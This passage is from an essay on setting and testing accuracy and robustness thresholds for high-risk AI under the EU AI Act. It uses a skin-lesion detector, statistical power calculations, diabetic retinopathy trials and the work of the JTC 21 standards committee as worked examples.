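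A budget also gives the provider no reason to improve once it has met the limit. Safety engineers address this by requiring risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Risk above an upper limit is intolerable whatever the benefit. Below that limit, the provider must keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. If another 5,000 training photographs would cheaply raise sensitivity from 85% to 88%, the company has to collect them, even though 85% already satisfies the budget.

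The AI Act may demand more than ALARP does. The draft Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) called unworkable, especially if read narrowly. The final text of Article 9 (European Commission, consolidated version) requires risk reduction through design "in as far as technically feasible", which also leaves out cost. *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act* (2025) nevertheless treats the provision as a form of ALARP. The requirement that the remaining risk be acceptable, not zero, supports that reading. Until a court or a standard settles the point, a company takes a legal risk if it rejects a feasible improvement purely because of its price.

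### The state of the art

Because Recital 74 refers to the state of the art, a provider has to know what similar products achieve. If competitors find 92% of melanomas in the same kind of patient, a company that sets its threshold at 85% needs a good reason, such as far fewer false alarms or software that works with a cheaper camera. Comparing products this way raises thresholds as technology improves, and it doesn't require people to agree on the value of a life.

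Matching the state of the art doesn't show that a product is safe, though. If every product on the market misses a third of the melanomas on dark skin, a new product that does the same matches the state of the art. A provider also can't use this comparison for the first product of its kind, because there are no similar products to compare it with.

Published results are also hard to compare. Abràmoff and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 87% for their eye disease software in ordinary clinics, although a nearly identical version had reached 97% on a laboratory dataset. They attribute the gap to a stricter reference standard, a less selected group of patients, and photographs taken by clinic staff with four hours of training. A competitor who took 97% as the state of the art would be aiming for a figure that the software did not reach in clinics.

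For the skin-lesion software, the harm budget seems the best basis for sensitivity, because Article 9 is about the risk that remains. The company can then use the net benefit to work out how many false alarms it can accept. Comparisons with doctors and rival products are more useful as checks, because a level above both could still be too low. The company would need to explain a level below either.

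### Fixing the threshold and choosing the test data

The Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), advises in its non-binding guide to accuracy that systems should meet minimum levels set in advance. In practice, this means writing a dated plan that specifies the software version, metric, decision threshold, acceptance threshold, statistical test and rules for unusable data.

*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of a later eye disease system as preregistered. The trial was publicly registered on 29 March 2023, but enrolment had begun on 3 March. The company may well have fixed the plan before enrolment, since the US regulator advised on the design, but the public register alone cannot prove that it did.

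Even with a fixed threshold, a provider can repeat the test until its software passes by chance. Suppose the software has a true sensitivity of exactly 85%, and each test on 100 new melanomas has a 2.7% chance of wrongly showing that the sensitivity is higher. After ten such tests, the chance of at least one pass is about 24%. The provider therefore has to state in its plan how many attempts it will make, and it has to report the failures.

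The test data should resemble the patients, cameras and users that the intended purpose describes. Because melanoma is rare, a provider may reasonably add extra cases if they are typical. If they are mostly large, advanced melanomas that any doctor would notice, the measured sensitivity will be too high. Even with typical cases, precision calculated on such a set does not apply to the clinic, where melanoma is less common.

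Test cases must also stay out of development. The provider must not train on them or use them to make other development choices, such as setting the decision threshold. If a patient has several photographs, the provider should put them all on the same side of the split. Otherwise the software may do well on a test image because its training data included the same patient's skin, lighting and camera. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that splitting by patient makes it harder to balance properties that vary from image to image, but the provider wants to know how the software performs on new patients.

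Several photographs of one patient also contain less information than the same number of photographs of different patients. If each patient contributes m photographs, and the software's results on photographs of the same patient have a correlation of ρ, then n photographs contain roughly as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, 200 melanoma photographs from 50 patients, with a correlation of 0.5, are equivalent to about 80 independent photographs.

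### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose the company requires a sensitivity above 85% and its software finds 90 of 100 melanomas in the test. The result looks like a pass, but software with a true sensitivity of only 85% would sometimes do as well by luck. An exact binomial test calculates how often:

P(at least x found out of n) = Σ C(n, k) × 0.85^k × 0.15^(n − k), summed from k = x to n.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from n. If the software finds 90 of 100 cases, the probability is 9.9%. It therefore fails a one-sided 5% test, which gives a product that is exactly at 85% at most a 5% chance of passing. If it finds 180 of 200, which is also 90%, the probability is about 2.5% and it passes.

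A one-sided 95% lower confidence bound leads to the same decision. It is the lowest true sensitivity that the 5% test would not reject, and the software passes if the bound is above 85%.

| Found | Observed sensitivity | Probability if the true sensitivity is 85% | Lower bound | Shown to exceed 85%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 40.5% | 71.7% | No |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 3.9% | 86.1% | Yes |
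| 90 of 100 | 90% | 9.9% | 83.6% | No |
| 92 of 100 | 92% | 2.7% | 86.0% | Yes |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 2.55% | 85.8% | Yes |

The error rate chosen for the test also affects whether a result passes. Medical device trials often use a one-sided 2.5% test, which a result of 180 out of 200 would narrowly fail.

Good software can fail the test. If it has to find 92 of 100 melanomas to pass, software with a true sensitivity of 90% has only a 32% chance of passing. With 200 melanomas the chance rises to 65%, and it takes about 300 to reach 80%. If 1% of patients have melanoma, a company needs about 30,000 patients to get 300 cases, so companies add melanoma cases or settle for a lower threshold. The company bears most of the risk of a small test if the authority requires the lower bound to meet the threshold, but patients bear it if the authority accepts the observed percentage.

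Machine learning developers more often estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note. They draw many new test sets at random from the original one and measure how much the result varies. This works well with plenty of data, but if the software finds 20 of 20 melanomas, every redrawn set also gives 100% and the uncertainty seems to disappear. The exact method gives a lower bound of 86.1%. Neither method can correct for a test set drawn from the wrong patients.

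### Thresholds for subgroups

The Act requires accuracy figures for specific groups where relevant, and it is harder to show that software meets a threshold when the group is small. If the test includes 20 melanomas on dark skin, the software has to find all 20 to show a sensitivity above 85% in this group. If its true sensitivity in the group is 90%, it has a 12% chance of doing so. With fewer than 19 cases, even finding every melanoma would not be enough to show a sensitivity above 85%.

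A test this small is just as poor at revealing a problem. The software would have to miss at least seven of the 20 cases before the company could conclude, at the 5% level, that its sensitivity in this group is below 85%. If it detects 14 to 19 of them, the company cannot conclude whether the sensitivity is above or below 85%. If the true sensitivity were only 70%, the test would fail to detect the shortfall about 61% of the time. The company may therefore have "found no significant difference between groups" only because it had few cases.

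Testing many groups also makes a false pass more likely. If the software's true sensitivity is exactly 85% in each of ten groups, and each test has a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance that at least one group passes is 40%. This matters if the company plans to advertise the groups in which its product did well. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of groups. Each test is then allowed only a 0.5% chance of a false pass, which requires at least 33 cases per group even with a perfect score.

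The company doesn't need to correct for multiple testing if it claims that the software exceeds 85% in every group and requires all ten groups to pass. The claim would then be false only if every group where the software falls short passed by mistake, and the probability of that stays below 5%. However, this requirement makes it harder for good software to pass. If each group independently has an 80% chance of passing, all ten pass only 11% of the time.

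The company could deliberately collect more cases from small groups, which is the best solution where such patients exist. It could set a lower minimum for each group in advance, alongside the overall threshold. Finding 19 of 20 cases is enough to meet a minimum of 75%. It could also declare the wide uncertainty in the instructions for use, or narrow the intended purpose, which is honest but leaves the excluded patients without the product.

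The law may also make it hard to collect more cases. Article 4a, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), forbids providers from sharing the sensitive data they use to detect bias. Two companies that each have data on ten melanomas on dark skin could not rely on this article to pool their records of ethnic origin.

### The IDx-DR trial

Medical device companies have worked with preset thresholds for years. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first autonomous diagnostic AI, IDx-DR, the eye disease software that Abràmoff and colleagues tested. It uses photographs of the retina to report whether a patient has "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy, without a specialist looking at the images.

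The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten American primary care practices in the first seven months of 2017. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took more detailed pictures with a different camera, and three expert readers graded these detailed pictures by majority vote without seeing the software's output. Each participant counted as one case, classified by the worse eye.

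The company, IDx, paid for the study, but several safeguards limited its influence. An outside firm locked the software before the trial and denied IDx access to both the software and the results until the data were final. The investigators made no interim analyses and discussed the endpoints with the FDA in advance.

The plan contained two numbers for each metric:

| | Null hypothesis | Performance goal | Observed | Lower bound (one-sided 97.5%) |
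|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 81.1% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 89.5% (556 of 621) | 86.5% |

The null hypothesis is the level that the trial had to rule out. To succeed, the trial had to show that the software's sensitivity was above 75% and its specificity above 77.5%, each in a one-sided 2.5% test. The performance goal is the level that the investigators assumed when they calculated the trial's size. If the software really performed at the goal, a trial with 149 diseased and 682 healthy participants would have at least an 85% chance of ruling out each null hypothesis.

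Abràmoff and colleagues write that the software exceeded its goals, reporting a sensitivity of 87.2% (>85%) after a statistical adjustment. The estimate is above 85%, but its lower bound is not. The trial showed convincingly that sensitivity was above 75%, and even above 81%, but software with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would find 173 or more of 198 cases in about one trial in five. The software needed to find 179 to rule out 85%. For specificity, both the estimate and its lower bound are above the goal.

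To rule out a sensitivity of 85% or lower, the trial would have needed roughly 2,700 participants with the disease, and so more than 11,000 in all, for the same 85% chance of success if the true sensitivity was 87%. Setting the null hypothesis at 75% made the trial feasible, but it also meant that the software only had to beat 75%, so quoting 85% as the proven minimum overstates the result.

The measured sensitivity also depends on how excluded participants are counted. Of the 892 participants who completed the procedures, 73 were excluded, 40 because the expert grading was incomplete and 33 because the software rejected their photographs. If complete grading had contradicted the software in all 40 cases, the software's sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still above the null hypothesis value but below the goal. Ten of the 33 participants with rejected photographs had the disease. Counting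 those ten as misses lowers the observed sensitivity to 83.2%, though a clinic could still send such patients to a specialist.

Partway through the study, the investigators also began recruiting people with poorly controlled diabetes to get enough cases. They corrected specificity for this but not sensitivity. The extra cases may have been more severe than those in an ordinary clinic, and so easier to detect.

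Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of sex, race or ethnicity on sensitivity, but the evidence on subgroups was thin. Only 12 of the 819 participants in the analysis were Asian. At the trial's overall rate of disease, about three of them would have had retinopathy, which is too few to estimate sensitivity for that group.

### A recent counterpart

*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of AEYE-DS, a newer system for the same task that needs only one photograph per eye. The trials ran between 2020 and 2023, and the FDA cleared the system partly on their results. Several of the researchers work for the manufacturer. The performance goals were 82% for sensitivity, 3 points lower than for IDx-DR, and 87% for specificity, 4.5 points higher.

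| Trial | Camera | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEYE-1 | Desktop | 93% (83–97%) | 91% (88–94%) |
| AEYE-2 | Handheld | 92% (79–97%) | 94% (90–96%) |
| AEYE-3 | Handheld | 93% (80–97%) | 89% (85–92%) |

With the desktop camera, both lower bounds are above the goals. This is stronger evidence relative to the stated goals than the IDx-DR trial produced, and it came from fewer cases. The sensitivity corresponds to detecting 53 of 57 diseased participants. The software could pass with so few because it performed far above its goal, but the same result would not have been enough to show a sensitivity above 85%.

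Dvey-Aharon and colleagues also present AEYE-DS as more sensitive than IDx-DR with the same desktop camera, 93% against about 87%. This is weak evidence for a new state of the art, because the confidence intervals overlap widely and the systems were tested on different patients. A trial that tested both systems on the same patients would be far more informative.

The estimates for the handheld camera are just as high, but the evidence is weaker. The lower bound for sensitivity is below 82% in both trials, and in AEYE-3 the lower bound for specificity is also below its goal. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues acknowledge that AEYE-2 was small and say that AEYE-3 supplied the additional data. Pooling the two trials would probably raise the lower bound for sensitivity above 82%, but that would count as a preset test only if the company had planned it before seeing the results. A provider that required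 the lower bound for sensitivity to exceed 82% in each trial could have released the desktop version on these figures, but not the handheld one.

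## Fixed numbers in law or a duty to justify

IDx-DR and AEYE-DS do the same job, but their trials used different sensitivity targets. The AI Act also lets each provider choose its own threshold, as long as it can justify the choice. A legislator, a public authority or a standards body could instead set one threshold for every product of a given kind.

### The case for a fixed number

Providers benefit from a low threshold. A company that sets the threshold at 85% sensitivity rather than 90% needs fewer training photographs and is more likely to pass its own test, while patients suffer most of the harm from the extra missed melanomas. Competition and liability for harm give the company reasons to set a higher threshold, but probably not strong enough ones to remove the conflict of interest. If the law fixes the threshold but the company still selects the test photographs, the company can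 choose easy ones, so the law has to fix the test as well.

Comparing products, another intended purpose of fixed numbers, requires a common test but not a common pass mark. Article 15(2) of the Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks, which are shared sets of cases with agreed labels and a rule for scoring the results. If every provider ran its software on the same melanoma benchmark, a hospital could compare the products and decide which errors matter most. Someone would have to keep the cases secret so that providers couldn't train on them, and replace them as cameras and patients change. Article 15(2) doesn't oblige providers to use the resulting benchmarks.

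The best argument for a fixed number is that an authority can enforce it. Suppose an authority finds that the skin-lesion software has a sensitivity of 70%. If the law requires 85%, the authority can order the company to correct the product. Under a duty to justify, the authority first has to show that the company's reasons for accepting 70% are bad, and the company knows the product better than the authority does. The law would still have to specify how to test compliance with a fixed number, including whether the observed sensitivity or its lower confidence bound has to reach 85%.

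### The case against

The usual objection to a fixed number in law is that uses differ too much. The skin-lesion software needed a sensitivity of 85% to stay within its harm budget, assuming that 1% of patients have melanoma. In a specialist clinic where 4% do, all else being equal, it can miss at most 3.75% of melanomas, so it needs a sensitivity of 96.25%. A legal minimum of 85% would be too lax for the clinic, while a minimum of 96.25% might keep a useful product away from family doctors. This rules out a single number for all skin-lesion software, but a law could still set one for each purpose, or fix the tolerable harm and let providers calculate the sensitivity.

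Somebody has to choose a threshold under either system, even though people disagree about how bad each error is. An elected legislature has a stronger claim than a company to settle that disagreement, because it is about values. The disagreement is a stronger objection to fixed numbers when legislators hand the choice to a technical committee that voters can't remove.

Fixed minimums can also become outdated. A minimum that was demanding in 2026 may be easy to reach by 2031, and providers may treat it as a target and stop improving. A duty to follow the state of the art alongside the minimum would limit this problem. A minimum that becomes too strict, for example when the patient population changes, does more damage because it can block good products until someone amends the law.

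Finally, providers can game a fixed number, especially if it limits only one kind of error. They can also game a duty to justify by comparing their software with the least accurate doctors in the literature. An authority may find a manipulated test easier to spot than a one-sided argument.

### Two rules that contain numbers

The Entry/Exit System is the EU's database of non-EU nationals who cross its external borders for short stays. It stores facial images and fingerprints, which border guards use to check travellers' identities. Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329 specifies the quality of these images and how accurately the system must match them. As adopted in 2019, it sets a false match rate of 0.05% for comparing a traveller's face with the stored image, which means the system would accept about one impostor in 2,000. It also sets a false non-match rate below 1%, which means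 the system would reject fewer than one in 100 honest travellers, and an officer would need to check them more closely.

Because the decision fixes both rates, a supplier can't meet one limit by sacrificing the other. The task is also narrow. Two images either show the same person or they don't, so testers can obtain undisputed labels. The EU also commissions the system it is regulating, so the numbers work much like the specification in a purchase contract. The skin-lesion company, by contrast, sells to many clinics and doesn't control their patients or cameras.

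A system can meet an overall error limit even if its error rate is much higher for one group. Suppose that one traveller in 20 belongs to a group with a false non-match rate of 10%, while the rate for everyone else is 0.5%. The overall rate is 0.975%, which meets a limit of 1%, but the system wrongly rejects people in the smaller group 20 times as often as everyone else.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and brake a car on motorways and similar roads. One of its rules concerns another car that cuts in front. If v is the speed at which the automated car is closing in on the other one, the system must avoid a collision whenever

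time to collision > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s.

The time to collision is measured from the moment the other car intrudes into the lane, and the rule assumes that its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that. The formula comes from braking physics. A car braking at 6 m/s² needs v² / (2 × 6) metres to lose the speed v, and at a constant closing speed of v it would cover that distance in v / (2 × 6) seconds. The extra 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before the brakes take full effect. If the automated car is doing 60 km/h and the other cuts in at 30 km/h, v is 8.3 m/s. The system must then avoid a crash if the time to collision is more than about 1.04 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of about 8.7 metres.

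A test driver can reproduce this scenario on a track, and it is hard to dispute whether the cars collided. The regulation also shows that fixed numbers can become outdated. In 2022, two years after adopting the original version, regulators raised the system's speed limit from 60 km/h to 130 km/h. They could make that change quickly because the number was in a technical regulation that they amend regularly.

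In Regulation 157, the formula is a minimum within a broader duty to justify. The regulation also forbids the system to cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and manufacturers have to give the approval authority documents showing how they made the system safe. A manufacturer whose car passes the cut-in test but runs into stationary motorcycles therefore still breaks the rules.

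Melanoma software partly resembles these cases. The task is fairly narrow and biopsies provide reasonably good labels, but there is no agreed test, and the software is used in different settings. A regulator could set minimums for one well-defined use, such as referral of adults by family doctors, and require providers to justify any further trade-off between errors. A fixed minimum would make little sense for CV-sorting software because nobody can measure its sensitivity.

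### What harmonised standards do

In EU product law, such numbers usually appear in harmonised standards, if at all. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, writes the standards for the AI Act, according to the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. Once the committee finishes a draft, interested parties can comment in a public enquiry and the national standards bodies vote. The Commission then assesses the text and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.

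If a cited standard required a sensitivity of 90% for referral software, a company whose software reached it would have the presumption of conformity, and an authority that considered 90% too low would have to rebut that presumption. Standards remain voluntary, so another company could justify a lower number, but it would have to do so without the presumption.

The Commission requested separate specifications for accuracy and robustness, which its *General FAQ* lists alongside logging, transparency and human oversight. The request contains no accuracy figure, but according to the Commission's reply, its checklist for assessing standards requires them to leave no room for arbitrary choices, contain reproducible tests, and set requirements for the product rather than for the company's competence or resources. A standard that only told providers to choose a suitable threshold and write down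 their reasons would seem to fail this checklist. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

### The drafts on accuracy and robustness

Providers still have no standard on accuracy or robustness to follow. JTC 21 had planned to cover both in Part 2 of the AI trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). A comment period on that part ended on 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's record, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*. JTC 21 then rearranged the series.

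| Part | Subject in late 2025 | Subject now | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Logging | Public enquiry from 28 May 2026 |
| 2 | Accuracy and robustness | Transparency | German edition of the draft dated January 2027 |
| 3 | None | Human oversight | German edition of the draft dated September 2026 |
| 4 | None | Accuracy | Project begun 4 August 2026 |
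| 5 | None | Robustness | Project begun 4 August 2026 |

Two project pages from DIN, the German standards institute, both titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, record the start of work on new parts covering accuracy and robustness. Part 2 used to cover these subjects; it remains in place but now deals with transparency. Some catalogues still use its old title. DIN lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness" above a summary that mentions only transparency, while StandICT.eu uses the new title. A provider that orders Part 2 because of its old title will get a standard on transparency.

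DIN gives no reason for the change. The five parts now match five items in the Commission's request, in the same order, so JTC 21 most likely wanted one document for each legal requirement. The split also lets the parts on logging, transparency and human oversight go ahead without waiting for the parts on accuracy and robustness. The change would fit the Commission's complaint about structure and scope, although neither body has publicly linked the two.

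DIN gives no due date for Parts 4 and 5 either, but Part 1's schedule is a rough guide. iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, a catalogue entry for Part 1, shows that it reached public enquiry more than 15 months after the due date and that publication is planned for 30 May 2027, a year after the enquiry began. At the same pace, Parts 4 and 5 would have to enter enquiry by early December 2026 to be published before the rules apply to Annex III systems. Even then, the Commission would have no time to assess and cite them. The skin-lesion company has eight more months, so a standard could be ready for it if the enquiry begins in the first half of 2027.

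Publishing a standard doesn't by itself create the presumption of conformity. EN 18286, JTC 21's quality management standard, is further ahead than the rest of the series. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed it among the published standards in July 2026. But iTeh Standards recorded it as "not harmonized" after its final vote in June, so providers still had to wait for the Commission to cite it.

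### If no standard is ready

The Commission originally proposed to deal with late standards by applying the high-risk rules only once standards and other support tools were in place, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The amendment that legislators adopted in 2026 sets fixed dates instead, so Article 15 will apply whether or not Parts 4 and 5 exist.

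Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, for example if the standards bodies miss their deadline or produce standards that don't adequately protect fundamental rights. Complying with these specifications gives the same presumption of conformity as complying with a cited standard. A provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. A common specification with minimum accuracy levels would be the closest the Act comes to a number set by a public authority.

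In February 2026, however, the Commission was not planning any common specifications. It said it might publish guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate. Guidance would help companies understand what the Commission expects, but it creates no presumption of conformity, and a court could read Article 15 differently. The plan is also less useful when a standard is late than when it is inadequate, because the Commission can't assess a standard that doesn't exist yet.

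Without either instrument, the skin-lesion company would have to argue directly from Article 15, using a harm budget, trial results and comparisons with other products. Its notified body would have to judge that argument without an agreed benchmark, and two notified bodies might reach different conclusions about the same sensitivity. Providers of the biometric systems listed in Annex III can normally assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards or common specifications in full, but if neither exists, Article 43 requires them to use a notified body.

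International standards can fill part of the gap. Portail Qualité lists the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks and a draft revision of ISO/IEC 4213 on measuring the performance of classifiers. A provider could follow these to calculate its metrics and test its software, but it would still have to justify the level of performance it accepts. It also cannot assume that an international standard fits the Act. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and rejected it as a basis for the Act's quality management requirement because its concept of "risk" differs from the Act's.

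### General procedures or sector-specific numbers

Even if Part 4 is published on time, it may contain no thresholds. According to StandICT.eu, it will cover accuracy requirements for AI systems and will not be "specific to any particular sector". Such a "horizontal" standard has to serve melanoma detection, exam scoring and credit decisions, so it can hardly prescribe a minimum sensitivity. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also expect the standards to be limited to procedure.

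The draft of Part 1, on logging, partly supports this expectation. The sample that iTeh Standards publishes requires the provider to determine the level of traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose, wording similar to Article 15's. But the draft also attaches specific duties to certain features of a hazard. For instance, if the harm could be irreversible, the provider must keep its logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause.

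Part 4 could do the same for accuracy without setting a required sensitivity. Where harm is irreversible, it could require the lower confidence bound to exceed the threshold, or require a separate test for each important group of patients. Such rules would apply across sectors and would still stop the skin-lesion company from passing on a lucky result, but they would not establish whether 85% is enough.

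In 2025, Tamponi and colleagues proposed organising the standards in layers, with sector-specific standards adding detail to the general ones. For the skin-lesion software, the general layer could explain how to choose metrics and calculate uncertainty. A middle layer might cover image analysis. JTC 21 is already drafting a standard in that area, prEN 18281, on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems. A dermatology standard could then define which biopsies count as labels, how many melanomas on dark skin a test must include, and the minimum sensitivity for referral.

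Medical device standards already work this way. A general standard covers the safety of electrical medical equipment, and particular standards add requirements for each type of device. The one for pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, allows a typical error (measured as a root mean square) of up to four percentage points between 70% and 100% saturation. Any laboratory with the right equipment can check this limit, but it didn't guarantee that oximeters worked equally well for everyone. Sjoding and colleagues reported in 2020 that the devices missed low oxygen levels nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A sector-specific number protects small groups only if the standard also specifies who takes part in the test.

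The layered approach also has practical drawbacks. JTC 21 is struggling to finish the general layer, and each sector standard would need its own experts, enquiry and vote. In a narrow field, many of those experts would work for the few manufacturers whose products have to meet the standard, which would bring back the conflict of interest that a fixed threshold was meant to remove. It makes sense to begin with uses that have good labels and serious, well-understood harms, so melanoma referral is a better candidate than CV-sorting.

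### Speed, access and openness

To develop standards faster, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted measures that their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional. According to the law firm CMS, these include fewer stages before publication and a small group to finish the most delayed drafts. Several members of the technical committee warned that the measures could undermine consensus. The risk seems greater for accuracy than for logging. A small group of engineers can probably agree on how to store a log, but choosing a minimum sensitivity also means deciding how many missed melanomas are tolerable.

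Who sits on the committee therefore matters, but outsiders can't easily find out. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55% of the 143 members it counted came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society (Euronews, 2025). The Commission cites a questionnaire from the committee's inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half. The two counts may classify people differently, since a self-employed consultant could be "independent" in one and corporate in the other. The Commission holds no official statistics, and the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

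Corporate Europe Observatory wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the meeting minutes, and to apply rules like those for its own expert groups. The Commission replies that the conflict-of-interest rules for those groups would exclude AI providers, whose technical knowledge the committee needs. This is a good reason to let companies take part, but not a reason to keep the experts' affiliations from the public.

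Access to the texts is a separate dispute. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission argues that this applies only once it has cited a standard, and that releasing drafts and minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. Anyone may comment during the public enquiry, but by then the committee has settled on a draft. Patients who object to a threshold may never learn which alternatives the committee rejected, or why.

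In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. She closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026, having found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). In her view, the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their work before approving it. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make their procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions. Her office announced the outcome on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman can't compel the Commission to act on her suggestions, and work on the accuracy standard continues under the existing confidentiality rules unless CEN and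 CENELEC change them.

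## What robustness means and how a stress test is designed

Suppose the skin-lesion software finds 92% of melanomas in its main test, well above the 85% that the company's harm budget requires. Nearly all the test photographs were sharp and well lit, and came from the camera the company recommends. Article 15 of the AI Act also requires the software to be robust, so the company has to find out what happens when a photograph is blurred, a practice uses another camera, or the patient's age is missing from the record. No European standard on robustness exists yet.

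### Robust in what, against what, and by how much

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting Part 3 of ISO/IEC 24029, a series on the robustness of neural networks. The draft defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances" (ISO, 2025). Nobody can test a system under every circumstance, and no system could maintain its performance in all of them. For example, a system cannot detect a lesion in a photograph too dark to show it.

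Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, make the idea testable by asking which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes it must withstand. The provider then sets a tolerance, meaning how far performance may fall. In symbols, if M is the chosen metric, C the set of changed conditions and τ the tolerance for each, the system is robust when

M(normal conditions) − M(condition c) ≤ τ(c) for every condition c in C.

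The company might require that sensitivity fall by no more than seven percentage points when motion blur is up to a stated level. "Robust" has no definite meaning unless the requirement specifies the metric, the permitted drop, the type of disturbance and its severity. Software may keep its sensitivity under blur but lose specificity, or work well under blur but not in poor light.

In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) reach a similar definition from the philosophy of science and stress that the right tolerance depends on the use. Software that supports clinical decisions should have a much smaller tolerance than a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers. The relevant changes also depend on the use and on the type of data. They include noise and blur in images, and typing errors and unusual wording in text.

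### Accuracy, robustness and security

Stable answers alone don't make a system useful. A melanoma detector that always answers "no" gives the same answer when the image is blurred or the camera changes, but it finds no melanomas. Freiesleben and Grote therefore treat good performance in normal conditions as a precondition for robustness.

The choice of metric can also hide a failure. For example, when the test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 10,000 people of whom 100 are ill, it misses 10 of the ill people. If blur makes the test flag fewer people, so that sensitivity falls to 60% and specificity rises to 95%, it misses 40. Its statistical accuracy still rises from 90% to 94.65%, so a provider that measured robustness by statistical accuracy would conclude that blur improves the test.

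Security against deliberate attack needs a different measure, as Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, explain. Let f be the classifier, x an image and y its correct label. Robustness to ordinary corruptions is an average,

E over corruptions c of P(f(c(x)) = y),

in which common corruptions should count for more than rare ones. Robustness to attack is the performance that remains under the worst small change δ, up to a size limit b:

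minimum over ‖δ‖ < b of P(f(x + δ) = y).

Software that performs well on average under ordinary disturbances, such as a nurse's unsteady hand, can still fail when an attacker searches for the one change that breaks it. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, a 2022 paper, argues that adversarial examples, inputs altered just enough to change the answer, are not enough to assess robustness in the real world. The distance to the nearest failure is a poor guide to how often failures will occur in ordinary use. The two kinds of robustness can still overlap, as Hendrycks and Dietterich found when a defence that attackers had already bypassed made a network considerably more stable under ordinary disturbances.

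### Terms the Act leaves open

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) write in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that robustness is a new term in EU legislation and that the AI Act does not define it. They infer from Article 15 that robustness concerns unintentional causes of failure, while cybersecurity concerns deliberate ones.

The EU's Cybersecurity Act, however, also treats accidental threats as a cybersecurity matter. A certificate under that law can serve as proof that a system meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. If the certificate rests partly on tests of accidental failures, it is unclear whether the company can also use those tests as evidence of robustness. Some behaviour is hard to classify as either an accident or an attack, such as a job applicant deliberately rewording her CV to suit the screening software.

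Nolte and colleagues reconcile "appropriate" in paragraph 1 with "as resilient as possible" in paragraph 4 by reading paragraph 4 as the more specific rule, which makes the appropriate level the highest possible one. They add that Article 9 accepts some remaining risk and allows providers to balance requirements against each other. On this reading, the company couldn't stop improving its software just because it had reached a respectable level. But it probably wouldn't have to give up much accuracy on clear photographs for a small gain on blurred ones. Researchers disagree about whether such trade-offs are unavoidable.

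The Act also leaves "consistently" and "lifecycle" undefined. Nolte and colleagues suggest that performance might count as consistent if a metric varies little over time. This test can't be sufficient on its own, because software that always misses half the melanomas would pass it.

The Act regulates whole systems, while most research on robustness concerns models, such as the trained network that turns a photograph into a score. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must assess each component and combine the results. Providers should also test the assembled product, because a camera app that compresses photographs and a model trained on uncompressed ones might each pass alone but fail together.

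### Building the test

The company first lists the conditions it can foresee from the intended purpose. ISO's draft describes two ways to do this. In the top-down approach, the company divides the use into parts: who takes the photograph, with which camera, in what light, of which patients, and where the patient's age comes from. In the bottom-up approach, it starts with known failures, such as the software flagging pen marks on the skin, which a practice has complained about.

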